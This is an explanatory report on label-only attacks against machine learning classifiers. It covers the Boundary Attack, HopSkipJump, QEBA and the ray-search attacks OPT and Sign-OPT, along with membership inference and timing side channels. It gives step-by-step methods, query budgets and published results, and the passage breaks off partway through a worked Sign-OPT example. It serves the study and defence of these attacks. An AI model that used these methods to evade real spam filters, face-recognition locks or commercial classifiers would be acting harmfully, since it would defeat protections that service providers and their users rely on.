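# Label-only attacks on machine learning models and what side channels add to them

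## What a label-only attacker can see and do

In a label-only attack on a machine learning model, the attacker can submit inputs but sees only the predicted category, such as "spam", "no match" or "golden retriever", and not the numbers that produced it. The attacker tries to cause wrong predictions or find out what data the model was trained on. Papers also call this setting "hard-label" or "decision-only". Some attackers can also measure the computer's running time, power use or radio emissions, all of which can vary with the input.

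### Scores, labels and the boundary between them

Most of the models at issue are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and assigns it one label from a fixed list. In a neural network the last step before the label is a row of raw numbers, one per class: the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and fox computes the logits 2, 1 and 0 for some photograph. The softmax then gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These are the confidence scores, and the label is the class with the highest one, here cat. ("Confidence" is a loose word. A score of 0.665 need not mean that the network is right about two such pictures in three.)

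A photograph of only two pixels can be plotted as a point on a flat map, with the brightness of one pixel running east and that of the other running north. If every point is coloured by its predicted label, the map divides into countries. Their borders are the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. An attacker who gets scores also has contour lines, and the slope shows which way the nearest border lies. An attacker who gets only labels has less to work with, because each label shows only which country a point is in, not how close it is to a border. Real images also have countries and borders, but in far more dimensions. Even the small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers.

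### Levels of access

The strongest attackers have white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model. They have its architecture, its parameters and, in the definition of the US standards agency NIST (2025), its training data as well. The parameters let them compute the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest, and change the input in that direction. Few outsiders have this access. Researchers study it mainly to test systems against the worst case.

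With score access, the attacker cannot see inside the model, but each query returns confidence scores or logits. The attacker cannot compute the gradient but can estimate it by changing the input slightly, querying again and comparing the two scores. Some services return scores for only the top few classes. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Google Cloud Vision, whose scores did not add up to one.

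Label-only access removes the scores too. Ilyas and colleagues extended the term to services that return several labels in order of probability, but here it means only the top label. In the last setting, the attacker sees the label and also measures the computation through a side channel. This recovers some information, but someone has to get a clock or a probe close enough to the machine.

These levels are ordered by how much information the attacker gets, but published attacks do not always perform in that order. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers by what each assumes about the attacker. Few of the attacks were designed for an attacker who sees scores for the top few classes. When Suya and colleagues built a stronger attack for that case, it still did worse than existing label-only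 attacks, because more work had gone into those. They also point out that two attackers with label-only access may differ a great deal if one of them also has data like the training data, or a similar model to practise on. When they gave an older attack the help of such models, the result overturned a newer paper's claim to have beaten it.

Services that return only labels often do so because the product needs nothing more. A face-recognition lock reports a match or a mismatch, and in 2018 Google Photos tagged pictures without showing any score. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also cite privacy regulation and the limited resources of mobile devices, though they offer these reasons as background and did not survey providers. Some providers also hope that hiding the scores will protect the training data.

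### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong output. An untargeted attack on a classifier *f* adds a small change *δ* to an input *x* and succeeds if *f*(*x* + *δ*) is any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only if *f*(*x* + *δ*) is a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are harder because the attacker must reach the region of inputs that the model gives that label, which may not border the region containing *x*.

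Two common measures of how slightly an input has changed are the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness values between 0 and 1, and they change from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80). The differences are 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, here √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute difference, here 0.04. If all three pixels had changed by 0.04, the L-infinity norm would still be 0.04, but the L2 norm would rise to about 0.069.

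The choice of norm matters more as images grow. A limit of 0.05 in the L-infinity norm lets every pixel value change by up to 0.05, which on a CIFAR-10 image can add up to an L2 distance of almost 2.8. A perturbation size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the image size. Some researchers fix a limit *ε* and count how often the attack succeeds within it, while others let the attack run and report how small a change it reached. Neither norm measures visibility directly, so a small number is only a rough sign that a person would miss the change.

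### The query budget

The query budget is the number of inputs the attacker may submit. Suya and colleagues list its practical limits: providers cap the rate of requests, each query may cost money, and many near-identical images look suspicious. But an attacker who has the model on their own hardware, locked in an encrypted enclave, can query it as often as they like.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how losing the scores affects an attacker by running three targeted attacks on the same network, Inception V3, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with all the scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and about 2.7 million with the label alone. The success rates were 99.2%, 93.6% and 90%, respectively, although the label-only figure comes from 100 images and the others from 1,000.

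The jump comes from how they replaced the score. They added random noise to the image many times and counted how often the classifier still returned the target label. An image well inside the target label's region keeps that label under noise more often than one near the edge, so the count can stand in for the score, but each count takes many queries where a score takes one. They cite one commercial image classifier that charged $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance. At that rate, the median label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 per image, compared with less than $30 with scores.

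Those figures are from 2018, and attacks now need far fewer queries. NIST reports that recent attacks on closed models typically need fewer than 1,000, but its figure doesn't separate targeted attacks from untargeted ones, or attacks that use scores from those that use only labels. Liu and colleagues focus on attacks limited to fewer than 100 queries.

### Learning about the training data

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training set. This matters when membership is secret. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, proving that someone's record was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The attack works because models usually fit their training examples somewhat better than new ones. The simplest test using scores is a cut-off. *Knowledge Cross-Distillation for Membership Privacy* (2021) includes several such tests,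 one of which guesses "member" when the score for the record's true class is high enough. An attacker who sees only labels has no score to compare with the cut-off and must find a substitute. Any such test will be wrong about some records. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly counts as members.

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole set of records by pooling weak evidence from many of them. It is typically used by a dataset's owner who suspects that a company trained on it without permission. Suppose a test is right about a single record 52% of the time. Over 10,000 independent records, it will be right about 5,200 times, which is strong evidence because a coin would be right about 5,000 times, give or take 50. But pooling also magnifies any flaw in the test. If the owner's records are merely more typical than the comparison records,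 that small difference adds up too, and the owner accuses an innocent company. The false-positive rate here is the share of models not trained on the dataset that the test would flag.

A side channel is information that leaks through how a computation runs rather than through its output. In cryptography, *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000) defined side-channel cryptanalysis as cryptanalysis "using implementation data". For a machine learning model, such data might be the time between sending a picture and getting its label, the current that a chip draws, or the electromagnetic field around it. A program that skips work on some inputs finishes sooner on those inputs, and an attacker can measure the difference. Raw measurements are seldom easy to interpret, so many attackers start with profiling, in which they measure a copy of the target device or system whose internal values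 they can look up, and learn which signal corresponds to which value. The obvious defence against timing attacks is constant-time inference, which means running the model so that the time taken does not depend on the input's content.

### Where the problem comes from

Cryptographers faced both parts of this problem first. Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed how to recover a secret key from running times. The software he considered performs an extra multiplication only when a bit of the key is 1. An attacker who already has the first few bits guesses the next, calculates how long the work so far should have taken, and subtracts this from the measured times. The remaining times vary less if the guess is right than if it is wrong. With 250 timings per comparison, the right guess left less variation than a wrong one in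 88.5% of Kocher's trials. He also warned that it is hard to make software run in fixed time, because compilers and memory caches introduce variations, and that random delays only force the attacker to collect more measurements.

The other half is the oracle attack, in which a system reveals one yes/no answer about whatever it receives. *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) considered servers that decrypt a message and then reveal whether the filler bytes at its end have the right format. An attacker without the key can decipher an eight-byte block in 1,024 attempts on average by repeatedly altering a forged message and checking the server's answer. Vaudenay counted that answer as a side channel, but this report uses the term only for time, power and emission, because a label is a model's intended output. He also found the attack much less practical against servers that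 end the session at the first badly formed message, which in effect gives the attacker a very small query budget.

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) brought the question to machine learning. A year earlier, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues had worked out the best strategy for a spammer who knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek considered that assumption unrealistic. Their spammer can only send messages and learn whether the filter blocks them, and they asked how many messages the spammer must test to get one through while weakening it as little as possible.

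Their filter is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds up the products and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. A yes/no answer does not reveal the difference between the sum and the threshold, which they call the gap. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker can recover the gap as follows.

1. Start with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and turn the first into the second a feature at a time. At some point the answer flips, so the feature that changed last must carry weight.
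2. Search along that feature for the flipping point, halving the interval with each query, until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold.
3. Move one unit away along the same feature, and then test how far every other feature has to move to flip the answer again. If a quarter of a unit is enough, that feature weighs four times as much as the first.

The attacker now has all the weights up to a common factor, and changes the one feature that has the most effect relative to its cost. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost of evasion, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Words in an email are harder because each word is either present or absent, so the attacker can't search by repeatedly halving a range of values. For that case, they gave a cruder trial-and-error procedure that needs at most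 twice the minimum number of changes if every change has the same cost.

Lowd and Meek tried the cruder procedure on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on the words the spammer could use, and the median disguise needed at most 17% more word changes than the smallest possible one. These medians exclude the 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other in which the attacker never found a first feature that carried weight. The filters stayed the same throughout, and Lowd and Meek left open how well such an attack would work against a filter that its operator frequently retrains.

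A neural network is a harder target because its boundary curves and no single set of weights describes it. The search by halving still works along any one line. For an image *x* with label *y*, Liu and colleagues define the boundary distance in a direction *v* as the smallest positive *r* at which *f*(*x* + *r*·*v*) differs from *y*. Once the attacker has found a point on that line with a different label, about ten more queries locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the distance between *x* and that point. But the space has thousands of dimensions, and after searching in one direction the attacker still doesn't know which to try next. A single label does not show how close an input is to the boundary, so attackers need further queries or measurements to find out.

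## Adversarial examples from labels alone: the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

An attacker who makes small changes to a correctly classified image gets the same label back almost every time and learns almost nothing. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead starts from an image that already gets the wrong label, even if it looks nothing like the original. It then moves that image closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Earlier label-only attacks such as Lowd and Meek's worked on linear filters and other simple classifiers, but this one also worked on deep networks that classify ordinary photographs.

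### The Boundary Attack

In an untargeted attack, the attacker starts from an image whose pixel values are all drawn at random, and draws again if the model gives it the original image's label. In a targeted attack, the attacker starts from any image that the model puts in the target class. Both attacks then repeat three steps.

1. Take a random sideways step. Its length is a fraction *δ* of the current distance to the original, and it keeps that distance the same, so the image moves along a sphere centred on the original.
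2. Query the model. If the label is still wrong, move a fraction *ε* of the distance straight towards the original and query again.
3. Keep the new image if its label is wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous image and draw another random step.

If the image is at distance 10 from the original, with *δ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.01, the attacker tries a sideways step of length 1 and then an inward step of length 0.1. The sideways step brings the image no closer to the original, but it sometimes moves the image farther from the boundary, which leaves room for the inward step.

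The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. A smooth boundary looks flat up close, so a random sideways step from a point on it is about equally likely to land on either side, and about half of these steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the boundary bends within the length of the step, and the attack shortens *δ*. If half or more do, it lengthens *δ*. It also shortens *ε* when too many inward steps fail and lengthens it when too few fail. Inward steps must get smaller to succeed as the image approaches the original, and the attack has converged when *ε* reaches zero.

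Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the gradient. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack runs a long numerical optimisation. The test images came from MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The table gives the typical change per pixel value for untargeted attacks, as a percentage of the full brightness range, calculated as the square root of the median squared change they reported.

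| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | 0.24% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 0.27% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Boundary Attack | 6.0% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

An attacker who saw only labels found adversarial examples about as close to the original inputs as attackers who knew the whole network did. In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack's changes were 5% to 32% larger than Carlini-Wagner's. The comparison may slightly favor the Boundary Attack, because Brendel and colleagues left Carlini-Wagner at its default settings.

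The Boundary Attack needed far more queries than attacks that use gradients. On ResNet-50, it ran the network an average of 1.2 million times per image over 20 images. DeepFool needed 7 forward runs and 37 gradient computations, and Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 of each. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Ilyas and colleagues cite, 1.2 million queries would cost about $2,900. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, an image that the network classified as a Dalmatian clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries, with no visible trace of the dog.

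The Boundary Attack does not use gradients, so it is also immune to defences that hide them. One such defence, defensive distillation, divides all of a network's logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not in use. Without the division, the logits are so large that the softmax gives scores of almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient that many white-box attacks follow nearly vanishes. Removing the division does not change the label, because the largest logit stays the largest. FGSM failed on the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded with changes to the input that were about 8% larger than on the ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes on distilled and ordinary networks fairly similar, which understates the difference for CIFAR-10.

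Brendel and colleagues also attacked two models that the company Clarifai offered online, one that recognized more than 500 brands and one that recognized more than 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack received only the top name. For some pictures, including ones of the Shell and SAP logos, the altered image was as close to the original as in the attacks on ImageNet networks. For most, the typical change was between 3% and 10% of the brightness range, which left slightly noticeable noise in some of them. The paper shows ten examples, which are good evidence that the attack can work on a commercial service, but it gives neither a success rate nor query counts for this test.

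### HopSkipJump, step by step

The Boundary Attack uses each answer only to decide whether to keep a step. In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) saw this as wasteful, since a step rejected for landing on the wrong side of the boundary also carries information about where the boundary runs. Their attack combines the answers to many small random steps to estimate which way the boundary faces, then takes one larger step in that direction.

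*S*(*x*) is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the original class. In a targeted attack, it is the target's score minus the highest other score. The boundary is where *S* = 0. The attacker cannot see *S*, only its sign *φ*, which is +1 if the attack succeeds at *x* and −1 if it does not. Each round has three parts.

The first is a binary search for the boundary along the line between the original image and the current misclassified one, using the same repeated halving as Lowd and Meek. For the L2 norm, the search stops when the remaining interval is at most *d*^(−3/2) of the starting distance, where *d* is the number of pixel values. The attacker keeps the misclassified end of that interval. The search takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which has 150,528 values.

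The second part estimates the gradient of *S* at this point. The attacker draws *B* random directions *u*₁, …, *u_B* of length 1, moves a tiny distance *δ* along each, and records the answers *φ*₁, …, *φ_B*. The basic estimate is

(1/*B*) Σ *φ*ᵢ *u*ᵢ.

The attack averages randomly sampled directions, giving each a plus sign if it keeps the wrong label and a minus sign if it loses it. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate.

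It has a flaw when the point is not exactly on the boundary. The binary search stops slightly inside the wrong-label side, so more probes return +1 than −1, and the surplus adds random directions to the sum without adding information. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average answer *φ̄* as a baseline:

(1/(*B* − 1)) Σ (*φ*ᵢ − *φ̄*) *u*ᵢ.

Suppose 70 of 100 probes return +1 and 30 return −1. The average is 0.4, and subtracting it from each answer gives the +1 answers a weight of 0.6 and the −1 answers a weight of −1.4. If all the probes return the same answer, every weight is zero and there is no estimate.

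Finally, the attacker searches for a step size. They first try a step along the estimated direction with length equal to the current distance to the original divided by √*t*, where *t* is the round number. If the model no longer gives the resulting image a wrong label, they halve the step until it does. The image is now further inside the wrong-label region, and the next binary search moves it back towards the original. To minimise the L-infinity norm instead, the attacker changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimate.

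HopSkipJump uses most of its queries for probes. It sends 100 in the first round and increases the number in proportion to √*t*, where *t* is the round number, so a budget of 1,000 queries covers about five rounds. The probes in a round do not depend on each other, so the attacker can send them all at once, whereas the Boundary Attack must wait for each answer before choosing its next step.

### What Chen and colleagues proved and measured

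In HopSkipJump, the image provably converges to a stationary point, where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. Let *r* be the cosine of the angle between that line and the gradient of *S*, so that *r* = 1 at a stationary point. If the step in round *t* is the distance to the original times *t*^(−*q*), with *q* strictly between 1/2 and 1, then 1 − *r* is at most a constant times *t*^(*q*−1). The theorem assumes a two-class classifier and a smooth *S* whose gradient never vanishes on the boundary.

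This guarantee assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient, which an attacker with only labels does not. The attack also sets *q* to 1/2, just outside the range that the theorem covers, and a stationary point may not be the closest point on the boundary. A second theorem shows that as *δ* shrinks to zero, the average of the gradient estimate over all possible random probes points in the true direction. It does not bound the error of a single estimate from 100 probes. A third theorem shows that subtracting the baseline reduces the random error when the answers are uneven enough, but no theorem covers the whole attack as it runs on labels.

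The experiments are stronger evidence. The table gives median L2 distances for two of the attacked networks, both ResNets, after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

| Task | Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
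| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, an untargeted HopSkipJump attack with 5,000 queries got closer to the original image than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. A distance of 0.56 on a CIFAR-10 image is a typical change of 1% of the brightness range. The Boundary Attack's distance was five times HopSkipJump's at 1,000 queries, 11 times at 5,000 and twice at 20,000. On MNIST, the two attacks were practically level at 20,000 queries. HopSkipJump also beat Opt, an early ray search attack, which looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest to the original. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 1,000 images, but the ImageNet figures come from only 100, drawn from ten classes.

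Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump still needs 10,000 to 20,000 queries to produce good targeted examples on ImageNet. Even with 25,000, it did not match the average distance of 0.96 that they report for the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. They suspect this is partly because the attack starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, which may lead it to a poor stationary point. Such starts are still common. Liu and colleagues argue that research on these attacks has concentrated on the search and neglected where it begins, which matters most when the attacker is limited to fewer than 100 queries.

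Chen and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump against three defences. On a distilled MNIST network, with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, it succeeded on 86% of images with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. The second defence, region-based classification, takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of each input. This blurs the boundary and made the binary search unstable, but once they stopped the search earlier, the attack succeeded on 82% of images with 2,000 queries. Adversarial training worked much better, because it moves the boundary further from the images instead of making it harder to find. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for BIM, a white-box attack that repeats FGSM in small steps. HopSkipJump also worked on a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has no gradient.

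Chen and colleagues point out a weakness shared by all the label-only attacks of their time: they have to query the model near the boundary. A provider could limit such queries, or return "unknown" whenever the model's confidence is low, but Chen and colleagues did not test either defense. The second seems doubtful against a targeted attack, because the attacker can follow the boundary between "unknown" and the target label instead. That boundary lies deeper in the target's region, so the attacker would need a larger change to reach it.

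### Why labels are enough at the boundary

To see how 100 yes/no answers can replace 100 scores, suppose the boundary near the current image is flat. Let *g* be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and pointing to the wrong-label side, which is the direction the attacker wants. Each probe *u* is a random unit vector in *d* dimensions. It has a part along *g*, whose length *a* may be positive or negative, and a part perpendicular to *g*. The squares of a probe's components along *d* perpendicular axes add up to 1, so *a*² is 1/*d* on average. On a CIFAR-10 image, *a* typically has a magnitude of about 0.018, so the probe is almost entirely perpendicular to *g*.

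An attacker with exact scores can find *a*, up to a factor common to all the probes, by comparing the score at the probe with the score at the current image, but an attacker with only labels learns just the sign of *a*.

Take the labels first. The estimate adds up the probes after flipping those with a negative sign. All the parts along *g* then point the same way. Their average length is √(2/(π*d*)), the mean absolute value of a bell curve with variance 1/*d*, so *B* probes add up to *B*√(2/(π*d*)). The sideways parts have a length of almost 1 and point in random directions, so they mostly cancel. Their sum has a length of about √*B*. Dividing the sideways length by the useful length gives √(π*d*/2*B*), and by Pythagoras the cosine of the angle between the estimate and *g* is

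1/√(1 + π*d*/2*B*) with labels.

With scores, the attacker multiplies each probe by *a*, which gives more weight to probes that point clearly towards the boundary or away from it. The parts along *g* now have length *a*² and add up to *B*/*d*. The sideways parts have a length of about |*a*| each, and their sum is about √(*B*/*d*). The ratio of sideways to useful length is √(*d*/*B*), and the cosine is

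1/√(1 + *d*/*B*) with scores.

A cosine of 1 would mean a perfect estimate, and 0 would mean a useless one. For a CIFAR-10 image, with *d* = 3,072 and *B* = 100, the formulas give about 0.14 with labels and 0.18 with scores. For an ImageNet image, with *d* = 150,528 and the same *B*, they give about 0.021 and 0.026.

The label formula agrees with an exact result. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, derived the expected cosine for probes that are all at right angles to each other. Their work concerns ray search, but the algebra is the same. With Γ for the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, the expected cosine is

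√*B* · Γ(*d*/2) / (Γ((*d*+1)/2) · √π).

For 100 probes on a CIFAR-10 image, this comes to 0.144. They also proved that, with exact scores, the best estimate is the projection of the true gradient onto the space the probes span. For 100 random directions at right angles to each other, that projection has a cosine of about √(*B*/*d*) with the true gradient, again 0.18.

Losing the scores therefore lowers the cosine by about a fifth. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the attacker can make up for this with π/2 times as many probes, so 157 labels give as good an estimate as 100 exact scores. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues found that their label-only attack took more than 200 times as many queries as the attack with scores. Most of that increase probably came from their stand-in for the score, which takes many queries to compute, rather than from the loss of the scores itself. But the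 factor of π/2 leaves out the queries needed to reach the boundary and return to it in every round, which an attacker with scores does not need.

Labels are almost useless to an attacker away from the boundary, because very few probes cross it. Chen and colleagues bound the share that do. If the current image is a distance *h* from a flat boundary and the probes have length *δ*, the share is at most (2/*c*)·e^(−*c*²/2), where *c* = √(*d* − 2)·*h*/*δ*. For a CIFAR-10 image a tenth of a probe's length from the boundary, *c* is about 5.5, and fewer than one probe in ten million crosses. This is because almost every random direction in so many dimensions runs nearly parallel to the boundary. At a hundredth of a probe's length, about 29% of the probes cross.

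This is why the binary search has to be so precise. HopSkipJump's probes are only 1/*d* as long as the distance between the original and the image the search started from. Ten halvings would leave an error of up to a thousandth of that distance, three times the length of a probe on a CIFAR-10 image, so every probe might return the same label. With 18 halvings, *c* is at most about 1, and at least 16% of the probes cross. Longer probes would allow a less precise search, but the boundary is flat only over short distances, so its curvature would distort the estimate.

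The attack makes progress with an estimate whose cosine is 0.14, even though that estimate is more than 80 degrees off. A move of length 1 in that direction goes 0.14 deeper into the wrong-label side, and most of the remaining movement is sideways and harmless. A single random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.014 and points the wrong way half the time. Pooling *B* probes improves the cosine by a factor of √*B*, here ten. Doubling the cosine therefore takes four times as many queries.

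Adding dimensions raises the number of queries needed far more than losing the scores does. Both formulas depend only on the ratio of *d* to *B*, so an attacker with or without scores needs 49 times as many probes for the same accuracy on an image with 49 times as many values. On ImageNet, matching the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 estimate would take about 4,900 queries per round.

### Searching in fewer dimensions

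Some of those dimensions matter more than others. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so a good adversarial change often consists of smooth patches, whereas a probe of independent noise in every pixel is mostly fine grain. In *QEBA*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) kept HopSkipJump's three-part round but drew the probes from a smaller set of patterns, a subspace with *n* dimensions instead of *d*, and they tried three such subspaces.

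- **Interpolation.** Draw random noise on a grid of 56 by 56 pixels and stretch it smoothly to 224 by 224.
- **Low frequencies.** Use only the slowly varying waves of the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into waves of different fineness and which JPEG compression also uses.
- **Principal components.** Collect the gradients of other networks on 280,000 images and keep the patterns that account for most of their variation.

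Each subspace had 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the full number. The attacker needs only the image size for the first two, but needs other networks and a large set of images for the third.

Whether this helps depends on *ρ*, the length of the part of the true gradient that lies in the subspace, as a fraction of the gradient's full length. Li and colleagues proved that the expected cosine for very short probes at right angles to each other is

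*c_n* · *ρ* · √(*B*/*n*),

where *c_n* is a number between 2/π and 1, and close to 0.8 when *n* is large. Fewer dimensions raise the square root, but any part of the gradient outside the subspace is lost. A subspace chosen at random gains nothing, because its *ρ* is about √(*n*/*d*) and cancels the gain exactly. With *n* = *d*/16, the attacker comes out ahead only if *ρ* is more than a quarter.

Li and colleagues report a *ρ* of 0.5 in their experiments. By their formula, this doubles the expected cosine for 100 probes on ImageNet, from 0.021 to about 0.041. Their stated value of around 0.06 cannot be right, because it exceeds their own upper bound of 0.052 for these numbers. Doubling the cosine is still a large gain, since the attacker would otherwise need four times as many probes for the same result.

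Li and colleagues tested targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures and counted an attack as successful when the mean squared change fell below 0.001, a typical change of about 3% of the brightness range. With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 16% of the pairs and the three subspace versions on 36% to 42%. With 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 84% and the subspace versions on 96% to 98%. Fifty pairs is a small sample, but at a stricter limit of 0.0001 the gap was still wide after 20,000 queries (28% against 66% to 70%). At a looser limit of 0.01, all four attacks succeeded on at least 96% of the pairs by 10,000 queries. The principal components did no better than plain interpolation, although they require extra data. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 images were too few to find the best patterns in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

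Li and colleagues also ran the attack against face services from Face++ and Microsoft Azure, using one pair of pictures for each. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding distorts small probes before the service receives them. Li and colleagues therefore rounded each probe on their own computer first and based the estimate on the change that remained. The probes still have to be large enough to survive rounding, and HopSkipJump's default probes on a large image are far too small.

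*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent and much larger test that supports the use of subspaces. Both attacks were run on 1,000 ImageNet pictures against Inception-v4, a convolutional network built from small filters that slide across the image, and Swin Transformer, which uses the transformer design. The table gives mean L2 distances.

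| Network and goal | Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, untargeted | 10,000 | 11.65 | 3.66 |
| Inception-v4, targeted | 20,000 | 19.52 | 9.25 |
| Swin Transformer, untargeted | 10,000 | 10.64 | 7.02 |
| Swin Transformer, targeted | 20,000 | 12.75 | 8.91 |

The distances are well above those that Chen and colleagues reported for ImageNet. Chen and colleagues used a different network and reported medians, whereas a few hard-to-attack images can raise a mean. QEBA did better in all four cases, but by much less on Swin Transformer, so how well smooth patterns capture the gradient may depend on the network. The gain is not specific to HopSkipJump. When Xu and colleagues restricted their own ray-search attack to 9,408 dimensions, its mean untargeted distance after 10,000 queries fell from 9.30 to 3.92 on Inception-v4 and from 7.21 to 3.99 on Swin Transformer. On Inception-v4,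 it was still slightly worse than QEBA, which is five years older. The distance at which an attack stops also estimates how far the image lies from the boundary, which can help reveal whether the image was in the training set.

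## Ray-search attacks and how close their adversarial examples come to the original

A ray-search attack keeps the original image fixed and looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, whereas HopSkipJump moves a misclassified image along the boundary. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea with an attack called OPT. The attacker tries to find the direction *θ* that minimises *g*(*θ*), the distance to the boundary in that direction or, in a targeted attack, the smallest distance at which the model returns the target label.

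Unlike the label, *g*(*θ*) usually changes only slightly when the direction *θ* changes slightly, often even if the classifier itself isn't smooth. OPT also worked on gradient-boosted decision trees, within 30,000 queries.

Computing one value of *g* takes many queries. The attacker first walks outwards along the ray in small steps until the label changes, then finds the crossing by binary search within the last interval. Binary search alone could miss a nearer crossing if the ray enters and leaves the wrong-label region. Once the attacker knows roughly where the crossing is, they can start from the previous distance and move in or out by 1% at a time until the label changes, but each value still takes tens of queries.

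To decide where to turn, OPT tilts *θ* slightly towards a random direction *u* and measures *g* again. The slope along *u* is

(*g*(*θ* + *βu*) − *g*(*θ*)) / *β*, with *β* = 0.005.

OPT multiplies *u* by this slope, averages the result over 20 random directions, and moves *θ* opposite to that average. Each direction needs its own binary search.

Cheng and colleagues compared OPT with the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack. OPT used between 126,000 and 237,000 queries per image, and its average L2 distance from the original was 2% larger than Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST, 43% larger on CIFAR-10 and 61% larger on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the average distance was 1.94 for Carlini-Wagner, 3.11 for OPT and 3.77 for the Boundary Attack, which used slightly more queries than OPT.

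### Sign-OPT: one query per probe

Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Sign-OPT* that the attacker can learn whether *g* rises or falls without measuring it again. The attacker places an image at the old distance *g*(*θ*) in the tilted direction and queries the model once. If the label has flipped, the boundary is nearer in that direction and the probe gets the sign −1. If not, the boundary is farther away and the sign is +1. The attacker multiplies each probe by its sign, adds up the results and moves *θ* against the sum.

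Suppose an image has two pixels, and the label flips when 3*a* + 4*b* reaches 1, where *a* and *b* are the changes in brightness. The nearest boundary point is 0.2 away, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The attacker, who does not know this rule, starts with *θ* = (1, 0), and a binary search finds the boundary in that direction at a distance of *g*(*θ*) = 0.333.

1. Tilt *θ* by 0.1 towards *u*₁ = (0, 1). At the old distance, the changes are (0.332, 0.033) and 3*a* + 4*b* is 1.13. The label has flipped, so the sign is −1.
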